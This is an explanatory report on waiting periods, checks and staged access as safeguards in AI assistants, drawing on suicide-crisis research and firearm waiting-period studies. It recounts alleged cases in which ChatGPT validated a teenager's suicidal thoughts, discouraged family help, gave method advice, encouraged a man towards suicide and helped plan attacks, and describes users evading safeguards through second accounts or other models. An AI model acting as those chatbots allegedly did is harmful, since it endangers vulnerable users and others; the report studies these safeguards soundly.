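# Waiting periods and deliberate friction as safeguards in AI assistants

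## What deliberate friction is and where an AI assistant could use it

Deliberate friction is a delay, step or limit that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Lawmakers apply it to guns, marriages and doorstep sales, and software designers apply it to deletion. AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks on a computer. Friction gives an assistant some options between complying with a risky request and refusing it.

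Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out where a former partner now lives. The assistant could search public records and answer immediately, refuse, or accept the request but deliver the answer the next morning. It could also answer only after a check, such as having the user prove that they serve court papers for a living or having a trained reviewer read the rest of the conversation. Many people have a decent reason to ask, such as unpaid child support or a box of belongings to return, but a few mean to turn up at the former partner's door. An immediate answer would help those few too, while a refusal would also turn away everyone with a decent reason. The wait and the check are meant to stop the few without overly burdening everyone else.

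### The vocabulary

An "are you sure?" box that appears before a computer deletes a file is a very mild form of friction. A *waiting period* is a fixed time between asking for something and receiving it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two American examples in *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019): California makes firearm buyers wait ten days, and Florida delays a marriage licence by three days unless the couple takes a premarital course. A *cooling-off right* lets one side cancel a deal for a set period after making it, as when a householder signs for new windows on the doorstep and changes their mind two days later. People call both a "cooling-off period", but the difference matters a great deal for an assistant, because a user can't return information after receiving it.

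A *quantity cap*, such as a cash machine's daily maximum, limits how much someone can obtain at one time. *Staged access* gives riskier capabilities only to users who have passed further checks, much like having a learner drive with an instructor before driving alone.

Any of these tools can be used for *means restriction*, the strategy of preventing harm by making a way of causing it harder to obtain. For example, a host might take a drunk guest's car keys. The guest still wants to drive and may borrow someone else's car. That would be *substitution*, which is turning to another method, seller or source when the first is restricted. Substitution is easier for the user of an assistant, who might turn to a search engine, a rival company's assistant or a model running on a computer at home.

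### What a delay can do

A delay can prevent harm in four ways, and each works on different people.

A waiting period can let a *hot state* pass, meaning a period of strong emotion in which people choose what they would not choose when calm. A user who asks for a former partner's address at one in the morning, after a quarrel by text message, may not want it a few hours later. Sunstein explains the idea using psychologists' distinction between a fast, intuitive and often emotional "System 1" and a reflective "System 2" that needs more time. The wait works only if it outlasts the emotion, so its effectiveness depends on how long a suicidal crisis or a rage lasts. The person must also fail to find the same thing elsewhere in the meantime. A one-night wait does nothing to stop someone who has been planning for a month.

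A delay can also give a person or program time to check the request, with the result deciding whether it goes ahead. This can stop a user who has planned the request as well as one acting on impulse, because it doesn't depend on the user changing their mind. If the check took no time, there would be no reason to delay, and a longer wait will not improve a poor check.

A delay may also give other people time to intervene. A friend, a doctor or a police officer can help in ways an assistant cannot, but only if they know something is wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one way of telling them. An adult user names another adult in advance. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert this contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers share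 the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, so an assistant that held back an answer for ten minutes might release it before the contact had heard anything.

Finally, a delay can deter through inconvenience, because some people give up rather than wait. Economists call a burden that sorts people in this way an "ordeal". Sunstein discusses the case for ordeals: people who queue for hours for concert tickets show how much they want them, as they would by paying more in a market. He also calls this kind of friction a "singularly crude method of targeting", since a confusing form can defeat the people who most need a benefit. When a request is dangerous, the people who persist are those who want the thing most, including committed attackers, while those who drop out include the idly curious and a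 nurse with four minutes left of a break. Inconvenience is therefore best suited to harms that people commit casually.

One rule can do several of these things at once. A waiting period before a gun sale may give an angry buyer time to calm down while officials finish a background check, so a later fall in deaths would not by itself show which of the two mattered.

### Where friction can sit

Friction can be applied earliest at the account level, before the user has asked for anything. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers staged access to security professionals, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels. An individual researcher can apply for the lowest with a government photo ID and a description of their work, and the company aims to decide within two days. The next level, for organisations whose staff are paid to attack systems with the owner's permission,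 requires more evidence and has a target of two weeks. The highest level has no target. Approved users face most of the delay once, at the start, and are interrupted less often afterwards.

A service can also add friction to an account later, in response to what the user has done. In guidance for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that a series of risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could lead to extra checks on every request from that account for a time, including those on unrelated subjects.

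The next place for friction is the detector, the automated system that marks some requests as high-risk, or *flagged*. The detector makes mistakes because it can use only text and past activity and has no access to intentions. A *legitimate user* is a person whose request would lead to no harm, and a *false positive* is a harmless request that the detector flags. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, that its safeguards may sometimes catch legitimate security research.

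The *base rate* is the share of all requests that come from people who would go on to cause harm. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that come from such people. If a detector flags a thousand requests and five come from such people, its precision is 0.5 per cent. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate detector can have low precision, because a small error rate across a huge number of harmless requests produces more flags than the few harmful requests can.

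Sunstein describes the same choice in welfare programmes, where a stricter design turns away some people who qualify and a looser one pays some who do not. If all errors were equally bad, the better design would be the one that made fewer of them. But an AI assistant's errors are not equally bad, since a false positive may delay a user by a few seconds and a miss may lead to a death. This is the main reason to consider delay, which harms a wrongly flagged user less than a refusal would.

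The detector can trigger safeguards other than a wait. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, from the time of its GPT-5.3-Codex model, described sending suspicious traffic to an older model that was less capable at hacking. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining an access programme, which required individuals to verify their identity.

Friction at the answer delays or changes the reply itself. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, also written for developers, says the company may respond to a possible violation by delaying the stream of text while it runs further checks. It calls this delay an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" and treats blocking access as the more severe one. The text starts to appear only if the check passes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar process for ordinary ChatGPT users, who don't need to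 do anything while the check runs. The user experiences a wait, as in the third response in the opening example, but the outcome depends on the check rather than the wait.

Under OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, a user whose request was waiting for a check could immediately retry it with a faster, less capable model that did not use the extra check. Someone who only wanted a quick answer therefore lost little. OpenAI apparently reasoned that the weaker model's help would be less useful to an attacker.

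Milder forms are possible too. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) proposes that dialogue systems deliberately slow a conversation down to make it more reflective. In the case of the former partner's address, the assistant could do this by asking why the user needs it. It could also cap the number of private addresses it looks up for one user in a day.

The last place a designer can add friction is just before an AI agent acts. An AI agent is an assistant that does things for the user, such as buying, sending or deleting. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent that worked through a web browser. OpenAI sorted the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator was designed to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and on sensitive sites it paused if the user switched to another page. It was also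 designed to refuse some tasks, such as stock trading.

This pattern is still in use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode in which Claude asks before each action it takes in a browser. In every mode, Anthropic requires Claude to get explicit permission before making permanent deletions or entering potentially sensitive information into a website. OpenAI gives developers similar advice about purchases and other steps that are hard to undo.

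These confirmations mainly guard against the agent's mistakes. They do little to stop a user with bad intentions, who will click "allow". To stop that user, someone else has to approve the action. In its advice on security work, OpenAI tells developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a human has approved them, and to stop if no review is available. One advantage of actions over answers is that some can be cancelled before they take effect. If an email sits in an outbox for an hour, the user can still cancel it, which gives them something like a cooling-off right.

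### Sludge and positive friction

Friction can harm the people who face it, as when a gym makes a membership hard to cancel. The economist Richard Thaler called this "sludge" in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018). Sludge makes wise decisions harder, whereas a nudge, in the sense that Thaler and Sunstein made popular, steers people towards a better choice without removing any option.

Sunstein has used the word "sludge" in two senses. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, it is a neutral term for friction, which can do good or harm. In *Sludge Audits*, it covers only frictions that are "excessive or unjustified". Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, objects that the neutral sense would undermine campaigns to get rid of sludge, since some of it would be good for people. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, conclude from the narrower sense that friction with a valid purpose, such as self-control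 or security, is not sludge. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a safeguard because it depends on whether the friction is justified. Whoever imposes a delay should give the people it burdens a good reason for it.

The contrasting idea is "positive friction". In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen and Schmidt (2024) divide it into four kinds by whether it restrains or stimulates action and whether it serves a fixed goal or opens up new possibilities. "Saving me from myself" covers waiting periods, timeouts and other checks on impulse. "Questioning assumptions" interrupts habits, as a dialogue box does before a program closes. "Stimulating action" includes contracts by which people commit themselves to a goal. "Deprioritizing efficiency" includes the slow checkout lane where shoppers can chat.

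Safeguards against impulsive harm are mostly of the first kind. Much recent research on chatbots aims instead to keep people thinking. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) studies frictions that change how people writing with a chatbot contribute to its responses or use them. The system in *Who Thinks First?* (2026) releases an AI tool's abilities gradually as the user engages with the task. In such cases, the user stands to gain from the effort. A safety delay is harder to make work, since the user may resent it and the person it protects may be someone else.

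Users who resent friction look for ways around it. Chen and Schmidt note that Tesla's Autosteer required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and some drivers hung weights on it or wedged an orange into it instead. They also caution that more friction is not always better. The same ten-minute delay may be positive friction for a user in a rage and sludge for a locksmith, and the assistant has to choose the length of the delay before it can distinguish between them.

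### Three groups of request

High-risk requests fall into three groups, and friction has a different task in each.

In *self-harm* cases, the user is the person in danger. Hot states matter most here, and a friend or doctor can often help if the user agrees. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis services instead. Friction would apply more to ambiguous cases, such as a medical question that a nurse, a worried parent and a person in crisis might all word the same way. The assistant would have to delay only the risky information, which may help, and still reply, since leaving a distressed person without an answer probably wouldn't.

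*Violence or abuse against a known person* puts someone else at risk, such as a partner, a former partner or a colleague. A wait has some promise because anger can cool, but it is unlikely to stop someone who plans abuse over a long time, such as a stalker who has been searching for a year. The possible victim usually doesn't know about the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which covers all kinds of violence, describes trained staff who read flagged conversations in context. The company may close the account, and it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The police then have time to intervene, but the user did not choose them, and a mistake at that stage harms a legitimate user far more than a late answer does.

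*Technical misuse* covers requests for help with harms such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The victims are often strangers and the work may take weeks, so a passing emotion is unlikely to be behind it, and an overnight wait would only set the attacker back by a night. Legitimate users are also harder to tell from attackers here than anywhere else, because testing a system's security involves trying to break into it. Checks and staged access are therefore more useful than waiting. Some uses remain forbidden even so. Anthropic prohibits extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose at every level of its programme.

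## How long impulses to cause harm last

Most research on how quickly the wish to do harm fades is about suicide, because people who survive an attempt can describe the minutes and hours before it. There is less evidence about violence towards others, and it points to a much slower process, at least for mass attacks.

### How quickly people act

*Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (Simon, Swann and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston, Texas. All had either needed emergency treatment to survive a suicide attempt or injured themselves by an especially deadly method. Asked how long they had taken to act after deciding to attempt suicide, 24 per cent said less than five minutes, including seven people who said one second. According to *When?*, a web page from Harvard's Means Matter project on suicide prevention, another 47 per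 cent said an hour or less, so about seven in ten had acted within an hour of deciding. The people who acted within five minutes were less likely than the others to have expected to die, but their injuries were just as severe.

Estimates of how long a suicidal impulse lasts depend on whether it is measured from the first thought or from the decision to act. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) asked 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, about both intervals. Forty-eight per cent said they attempted suicide within ten minutes of the first suicidal thought of the current episode, and 74 per cent said they did so within ten minutes of deciding to. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day. ScienceAlert reported a similar split in another group of patients, most of whom put the time between decision and attempt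 at either under five minutes or over three hours.

Studies from other countries also find many short crises. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) covers 2,274 people who came to emergency departments in northern Japan over 12 years. The suicidal thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt for 60 per cent, two to seven days before for 22 per cent, and earlier still for 19 per cent. The review *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* includes one study in which 74 per cent of people acted within four hours of deciding and another in which more than half acted within 30 minutes of an argument.

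All these figures measure how quickly people act, not how long they would have kept wanting to. Someone who made an attempt five minutes after deciding might have been just as determined two days later if a locked door had stopped them. The figures do show that a barrier has to be in place before the crisis starts. They also suggest that people in the fastest crises may never consult an AI assistant, since ten minutes leaves little time to research anything.

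### A long history behind a quick decision

A sudden decision to attempt suicide can follow years of preparation. In *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 adults in the Netherlands who had attempted suicide in the previous year. Most had considered their method long before the attempt, with a median of six years. Yet the final decision was often abrupt and followed a particular event, such as an argument with a partner. Some participants called their attempts "impulsive but planned". One woman decided about an hour beforehand, after a disappointing test result, and said she no longer had to think because she had already worked everything out.

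Other interview studies also include accounts of both sudden decisions and careful planning. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 participants described a sudden decision, although one of them said the doubts had quieted but not disappeared. Participants in *Representing suicide* described something more like a carefully planned project. A student in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* reported months of build-up followed by attempts that were both opportunistic and "very planned".

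This complicates the Houston result. Simon's team acknowledged that some of the people they classed as impulsive might have worked out a method earlier, but argued that such a short gap suggested the attempt was unplanned. That argument is weak, because someone who already has a plan can carry it out in five minutes.

Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, more directly tested some researchers' suggestion that people who seem to act without warning made a plan in an earlier crisis, "shelved" it and later returned to it. If so, people whose crises come on fast should be more likely to have been suicidal before.

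Bryan's team recruited 2,744 patients at American military clinics, and 52 of them reported an attempt or near-attempt in the following year. Thirty of the 52 said that their suicidal thoughts or plans had begun on the day it happened or only afterwards. Of those thirty, 70 per cent had been suicidal earlier in their lives, compared with 77 per cent of the people whose crises had built up more slowly, though a comparison of 52 people could easily miss a real difference. Seven of the thirty reported no earlier suicidal thoughts, so plans made earlier and set aside probably don't explain every sudden attempt.

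For an AI assistant, the long period before a crisis may matter more than the quick decision to act during it. Most of Heesen's participants had searched the internet for information about methods. If people do this when they first settle on a method, they may ask a dangerous question while fairly calm, years before they use the answer in a crisis. An overnight wait would then end before the crisis began. Withholding the information could still help such a person, but delaying it overnight would not.

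### Doubts about survivors' accounts

Everyone in the interview studies described a crisis after it had ended, and many felt ashamed of it. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did. Interviewing people soon after the crisis reduces this problem. The Innsbruck team spoke to every patient within three days, and the Houston team completed more than three-quarters of its interviews within a week. Simon and colleagues argue that a person's own report, despite its faults, is the most direct measure of how impulsively they acted.

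People who die may differ from people who survive, but the evidence conflicts. Simon and colleagues thought that 24 per cent was probably too low for fatal attempts, because studies of deaths often classify most of them as impulsive. In Japan, however, Otsuka's team found that attempts were more dangerous when suicidal thoughts had begun earlier. Among people whose thoughts had begun over a week before the attempt, 25 per cent had used one of the most dangerous methods and 3.3 per cent died, compared with 9.5 and 1.2 per cent of people whose thoughts had begun that day. Deisenhammer and colleagues likewise found stronger suicidal intent in patients whose crises had lasted longer.

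A short delay may therefore be most useful to people who were less likely to die anyway. It could still save many lives because there are so many such people. The same-day group in Japan was more than three times the size of the slowest group and had slightly more deaths, 16 compared with 14. Otsuka's team could not establish when the thoughts had begun for another 544 patients, 52 of whom died, so this comparison leaves out most of the deaths.

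### How long the intent lasts

In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) asked 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts to rate on their phones how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to do it. Participants answered several times a day for 42 days and, during some hours, every ten minutes, so the study did not rely on their memory.

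Elevated states of suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. The wish to die lasted longer than the intention to act on it. A person's current intent helped predict their later intent for two or three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. Using only the widely spaced questions, the researchers estimated that a severe state of desire lasted 9.5 hours. Including the questions asked every ten minutes reduced that estimate to 1.4 hours.

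As a rough illustration, suppose that elevated states last two hours on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. The share still going on after *t* hours is then e^(−t/2). A ten-minute delay would outlast about 8 per cent of these states, a one-hour delay about 39 per cent, and an overnight delay of eight hours about 98 per cent.

Participants' elevated states varied widely in length. In part of the analysis, the team excluded states that lasted overnight, which makes the typical duration look shorter. The study tracked suicidal thinking, and a crisis that leads to an attempt may last longer.

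Periods of high intent also recur. Thirty-one participants gave 1,213 ratings of high intent in total, some only minutes apart. Someone who gets through one such period may have another a few days later, so a delay has to work each time.

### After the crisis passes

Delaying a suicide attempt can prevent a suicide, rather than only postpone it. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) followed up 515 people who had been restrained from attempting suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. Some 26 years later, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes.

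Seiden's result is strong evidence against the belief that a suicidal person will inevitably find another way, but weaker evidence that delay alone helps. Another person had stepped in, which offers more than a "try again tomorrow" message does. People who let themselves be stopped may also have been less determined than those whom nobody reached in time.

Research on patients who went to hospital after harming themselves has found similar results. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, combined the results of 177 studies. Within a year, about 16 per cent of patients had harmed themselves again and 1.6 per cent had died by suicide. Within five years, 3.9 per cent had died by suicide. *Preventing suicide*, a guide for families, gives a similar figure for deaths in the first year after an attempt but puts later deaths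 at 10 to 20 per cent. Even by the highest estimate, nearly four in five people do not die by suicide. But a risk of 1.6 per cent in one year is more than a hundred times that of the world population.

Many people in the interview studies had attempted suicide more than once, including two-thirds of the Innsbruck patients and 23 of the 27 Dutch participants. This doesn't contradict the reviews, because people who make more attempts have more chances to enter a hospital study.

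Most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide. For a minority, surviving only delays their death, and they need something to change in the time gained. When Heesen's team asked participants what could have prevented their suicide attempts, most spoke of not having felt taken seriously by the people treating them. A waiting period helps with this only if someone uses it to listen to them.

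### The hot-cold empathy gap

When people are calm, they underestimate how much pain, fear or craving will change what they want. Once in one of these "hot" states, they also underestimate how much it is affecting them, so they expect to go on wanting what they want now. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap, and applied it to patients' choices in *Hot-Cold Empathy Gaps and Medical Decision Making* (2005).

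The same gap distorts judgements about other people. In *Social Projection of Transient Drive States*, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people about to exercise, those who had just finished were more likely to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger.

One argument for delay is that a person in crisis may mistake a passing wish for a settled one. Leaving the choice to users might not work, because someone overwhelmed by emotion will see no reason to wait, and someone who feels fine has trouble imagining needing a safeguard. *Do people know how suicidal they will be?* (Coppersmith and Jaroszewski, 2024) notes that people with certain psychiatric conditions have been even worse than others at forecasting some of their future states. OpenAI's trusted contact feature depends on adults naming someone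 in advance, so the people who would benefit most may never switch it on. Designers who set the length of a wait are usually calm too, and may underestimate how hard a frightened or furious user will try to get around it.

### Attacks that take weeks to plan

Passing emotion explains much less about mass violence. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013*, examined 63 people who had killed or tried to kill others in populated places. Where they could establish the timing, 77 per cent had planned for a week or longer, and 46 per cent had spent at least a week on practical preparations, such as getting what they needed. Even a wait of several days could therefore have outlasted only a minority of the plans.

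Slow planning does give other people more time to notice. More than half of the attackers had revealed their intentions to someone else beforehand.

These rare and extreme crimes are a poor guide to a man who threatens his wife during an argument. Some assaults probably unfold more like a suicidal crisis. Simon and colleagues found that, among the suicide attempt survivors they studied, people who had been in a physical fight in the past year were more likely to have acted within five minutes. They suggested that trouble controlling aggressive impulses might explain both the fights and the quick attempts. But they timed suicide attempts, so we can only guess how long a person stays angry enough to attack someone else.

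### Time courses in chatbot cases

In *AB 1988* (2026), its analysis of a chatbot bill, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide or violence. Several involve ChatGPT, and they range in length from one evening to many months.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months, ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him extensive advice about methods. If so, delaying any one answer until morning would have done little, since he could have come back on another night. A parent or doctor would also have had time to help during those months, had they known.

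The case from Texas in July 2025 looks much shorter, but the man may have been suicidal for much longer than the four-hour conversation described by lawyers suing OpenAI. They say that ChatGPT encouraged the 23-year-old towards suicide during that conversation, and that he had already made preparations. No court has established their account.

A slower answer would not have addressed the lawyers' complaint, which is about encouragement. Stopping the conversation and bringing in another person might have. OpenAI's more recent target of reviewing a possible crisis in under an hour would be fast enough for a four-hour conversation, but too slow for the ten-minute crises that many of the Innsbruck patients described.

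In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The committee, citing a newspaper report, says he had planned the attack for six months and used ChatGPT to help structure the plan and draft a manifesto. No company could make its users wait long enough for an answer to outlast an intention held for six months.

A Canadian case suggests that even closing an account may not stop someone who has time to open another. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then discovered a second account, a form of substitution that didn't require switching to a different chatbot. Court filings allege that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack.

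The committee collected these cases because someone came to harm or nearly did, so the cases cannot show how many other users calmed down halfway through a conversation, or would have if the chatbot had paused.

### Matching the delay to the harm

The time courses below for suicide and mass attacks come from the studies above. Those for assaults, stalking and technical misuse are estimates based on how such harms usually unfold.

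| Harm | Likely time course | Delay that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt in a sudden crisis | Often minutes from decision to attempt; elevated suicidal states last one to three hours on average | Several hours or overnight, if it starts before the person has what they need |
| Suicide attempt after long-standing thoughts | Years of thinking, often with an abrupt final decision | Overnight, repeated at each crisis; useless if the person got the information years earlier |
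| Assault on a known person after a quarrel | Probably hours, sometimes days | Overnight to a few days |
| Stalking or sustained abuse | Weeks to years | No wait is long enough alone; a check or a warning to the victim matters more |
| Mass attack | Usually a week or more, sometimes many months | Days or weeks, and only if police, family or a school use them to step in |
| Cyberattack or biological weapon | Often weeks or longer | As long as a proper check of the user takes |

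## Firearm waiting periods

American gun laws are the best available test of whether making people wait prevents deaths. States have adopted and repealed waiting periods at different times over more than half a century, so researchers can compare deaths before and after each change. A wait of several days should outlast most suicidal crises, but it can help only people who don't already have access to a gun.

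In a state with a waiting period, a buyer chooses a gun, completes the paperwork and comes back days later to collect it. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six states and the District of Columbia applied a wait to every firearm in January 2024, and four more states applied one to certain types, such as handguns. The waits ran from 3 to 14 days. Other states delay buyers indirectly by requiring a permit, which takes time to issue. Nebraska allows officials three days to issue one, and New York allows up to six months, according to *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, Economic Journal, 2018).

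Edwards's team distinguish two ways a delay could prevent deaths. The "cooling off" effect works on someone in a passing hot state who wants a gun for immediate use but changes their mind before collecting it. The "fewer guns" effect doesn't depend on a hot state. Some people never buy a gun because of the extra trouble, so fewer homes contain one years later.

### Comparing states before and after

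A simple comparison of states with and without waiting periods would mislead. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* notes that states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. Fewer guns probably mean fewer gun suicides, whether or not a state has a waiting period. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states.

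Most researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose gun deaths fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a waiting period, and from 10 to 9 in states that change nothing. Researchers would credit the law with preventing one death per 100,000 rather than two, because the rate also fell by one in the states without it. This works only if the adopting state's rate would have changed by the same amount as the others' without the law. Researchers can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the law, but they can't observe what would have happened without it.

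Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, applied this to every change in state waiting-period law from 1970 to 2014. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + βW + γB + other factors

*W* is 1 in a state and year with a waiting period and 0 otherwise, and *B* is defined the same way for background checks on dealer sales. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for changes that affect the whole country. The other factors include poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. The number of interest is β. A value of −0.19, for example, would mean about 17 per cent fewer deaths, because e^(−0.19) is about 0.83.

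A remaining problem is that a state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, perhaps by spending more on mental health care. The Brady Act reduces this problem because Congress imposed it. From February 1994, it required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, and the buyer had to wait up to five business days while local police carried out the check.

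Some states already had a waiting period, and others ran instant checks that made one unnecessary. Luca and colleagues count 19 states where the Act created a new waiting period. In November 1998 a national instant check replaced the five-day process, and many of those states let their waiting periods lapse. Researchers could therefore track deaths as waiting periods began and later ended in some states, using the other states for comparison.

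The economists Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook published a leading study of this natural experiment in 2000, using deaths from 1985 to 1997. According to Edwards and colleagues, the only significant effect was a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 or older. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently. They argue that Ludwig and Cook put some states in the wrong group, since several "Brady states" already had a waiting period and others had chosen instant checks. Counting a state as newly affected when nothing changed for its buyers makes a law look weaker than it is.

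### Homicide

Using their corrected list, Luca's team found that the waits imposed by the Brady Act cut gun homicides by 17 per cent. They found the same reduction over the full period from 1970 to 2014, equal to about 36 fewer gun homicides a year in an average state. They estimated that existing waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year and that extending them to every state would prevent another 910. Homicides without guns did not rise, so would-be killers apparently did not switch weapons.

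Edwards and colleagues studied the years from 1990 to 2013 and found no significant change in homicides. They also found no effect on killings by spouses and partners, where cooling off seems most likely to help. Their explanation is that about 80 per cent of criminal offenders report getting guns from illegal or second-hand sources, where no dealer makes them wait.

Edwards's team also found a problem that may affect any study of homicide and waiting periods. In 12 of 27 versions of a test, lower past homicide rates helped predict that a state would adopt a delay. If homicides in those states would have stayed low anyway, researchers may wrongly attribute the low rates to the law. The same test for suicide found almost no such pattern.

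RAND's own researchers took a different approach in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), estimating the effects of ten gun policies at once from deaths between 1981 and 2019. Their Bayesian method starts with a stated belief about how large an effect is likely to be, then updates it with data to give a probability that a law reduces deaths. For waiting periods and gun homicide, that probability was 53 per cent. The central estimate was a 1 per cent fall, with a 95 per cent range from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise.

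Luca's 17 per cent falls outside that range. Schell's team assumed from the start that no single law would probably change gun deaths by more than about 20 per cent either way, which pulls estimates towards zero when there is little data. They also measured only the first five years after a law took effect. Even so, two of the three main studies found no reliable effect on homicide, and many killers never visit a dealer. The 17 per cent figure is too uncertain to base a policy on.

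### Suicide

The evidence on suicide is more consistent, though the effects are smaller than campaigners often suggest. Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods cut gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent over the full period, depending on which other factors they included, and by 6 per cent in the Brady years alone. But the full-period result did not hold up when they allowed for each state's own long-term trend, so some of the apparent benefit may be due to suicides already falling in the states that adopted waits.

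Edwards's team did allow for such trends, and still found that a delay cut gun suicides by about 3 per cent, with no rise in suicides by other methods. Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, used county records from 1991 to 2019 and found a fall of about 5 per cent in gun suicides and 2 per cent in all suicides. These figures are roughly consistent, since guns account for slightly more than half of American suicides and a 5 per cent fall in gun suicides should therefore reduce the total by about 2.7 per cent if nobody changed method. The difference between 2.7 and 2 could reflect some people switching methods, or it could be statistical noise.

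Goh and colleagues reported a larger figure in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. Using deaths from 1981 to 2024, they linked waiting periods to a 13 per cent lower gun suicide rate, according to *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* in Psychiatric News. The study was cross-sectional, meaning it compared places with different laws rather than following a change in law, so Goh's team could not conclude that the laws caused the difference. In 2024, the gun suicide rate ranged from 1.4 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 15.1 in Wyoming, states that differ in many ways besides their waiting periods.

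Other recent work is less encouraging. In *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates*, De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel (2026) tested eight laws in 637 counties between 2000 and 2023. They linked five, including permits to buy a handgun, to fewer gun suicides, but waiting periods were not one of them. Schell and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 2 per cent, with a 71 per cent probability that they reduce them at all. For all gun deaths, they estimated a 5 per cent fall, with an 86 per cent probability of any reduction. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all gun deaths, so the total could hardly fall by a larger percentage than both of them. The mismatch arises because the team modelled each outcome separately, and it shows how imprecise these estimates are.

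Schell's team argue that the data can't reliably isolate the effect of one law, because states often pass several gun laws together and each may have an effect too small to detect. Together, background checks, minimum ages and waiting periods cut gun suicides by an estimated 12 per cent, with a 98 per cent probability of some reduction. A state with every restriction in the study would have about 20 per cent fewer gun deaths than a state with none. This is good evidence for gun regulation in general, but it can't establish how much waiting periods contribute.

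RAND's reviews of other people's research have been more favorable to waiting periods than its own model. In the 2020 edition, RAND found "moderate" evidence that they reduce both homicides and gun suicides. The Trace (2020), a news outlet that covers gun violence, explained that this rating required at least two supporting studies and none that contradicted them. A study that finds no significant effect apparently does not count as a contradiction, since Edwards found none for homicide and the rating still stood. The fifth edition, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. In announcing it, RAND highlighted its greater confidence that permit laws reduce homicides.

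### The 12 per cent estimate

Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) report the largest nationwide before-and-after estimate in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, a discussion paper published by the economics network IZA. Using county records from 1959 to 2019, they found that adopting a waiting period cut gun suicides by 12 per cent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

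In an earlier draft with the same title, Hadah and Compta estimated a fall of only about 0.5 per 100,000, or 7 per cent, which they could not distinguish from no effect. They first circulated that draft in 2021 and still reported this result in August 2025.

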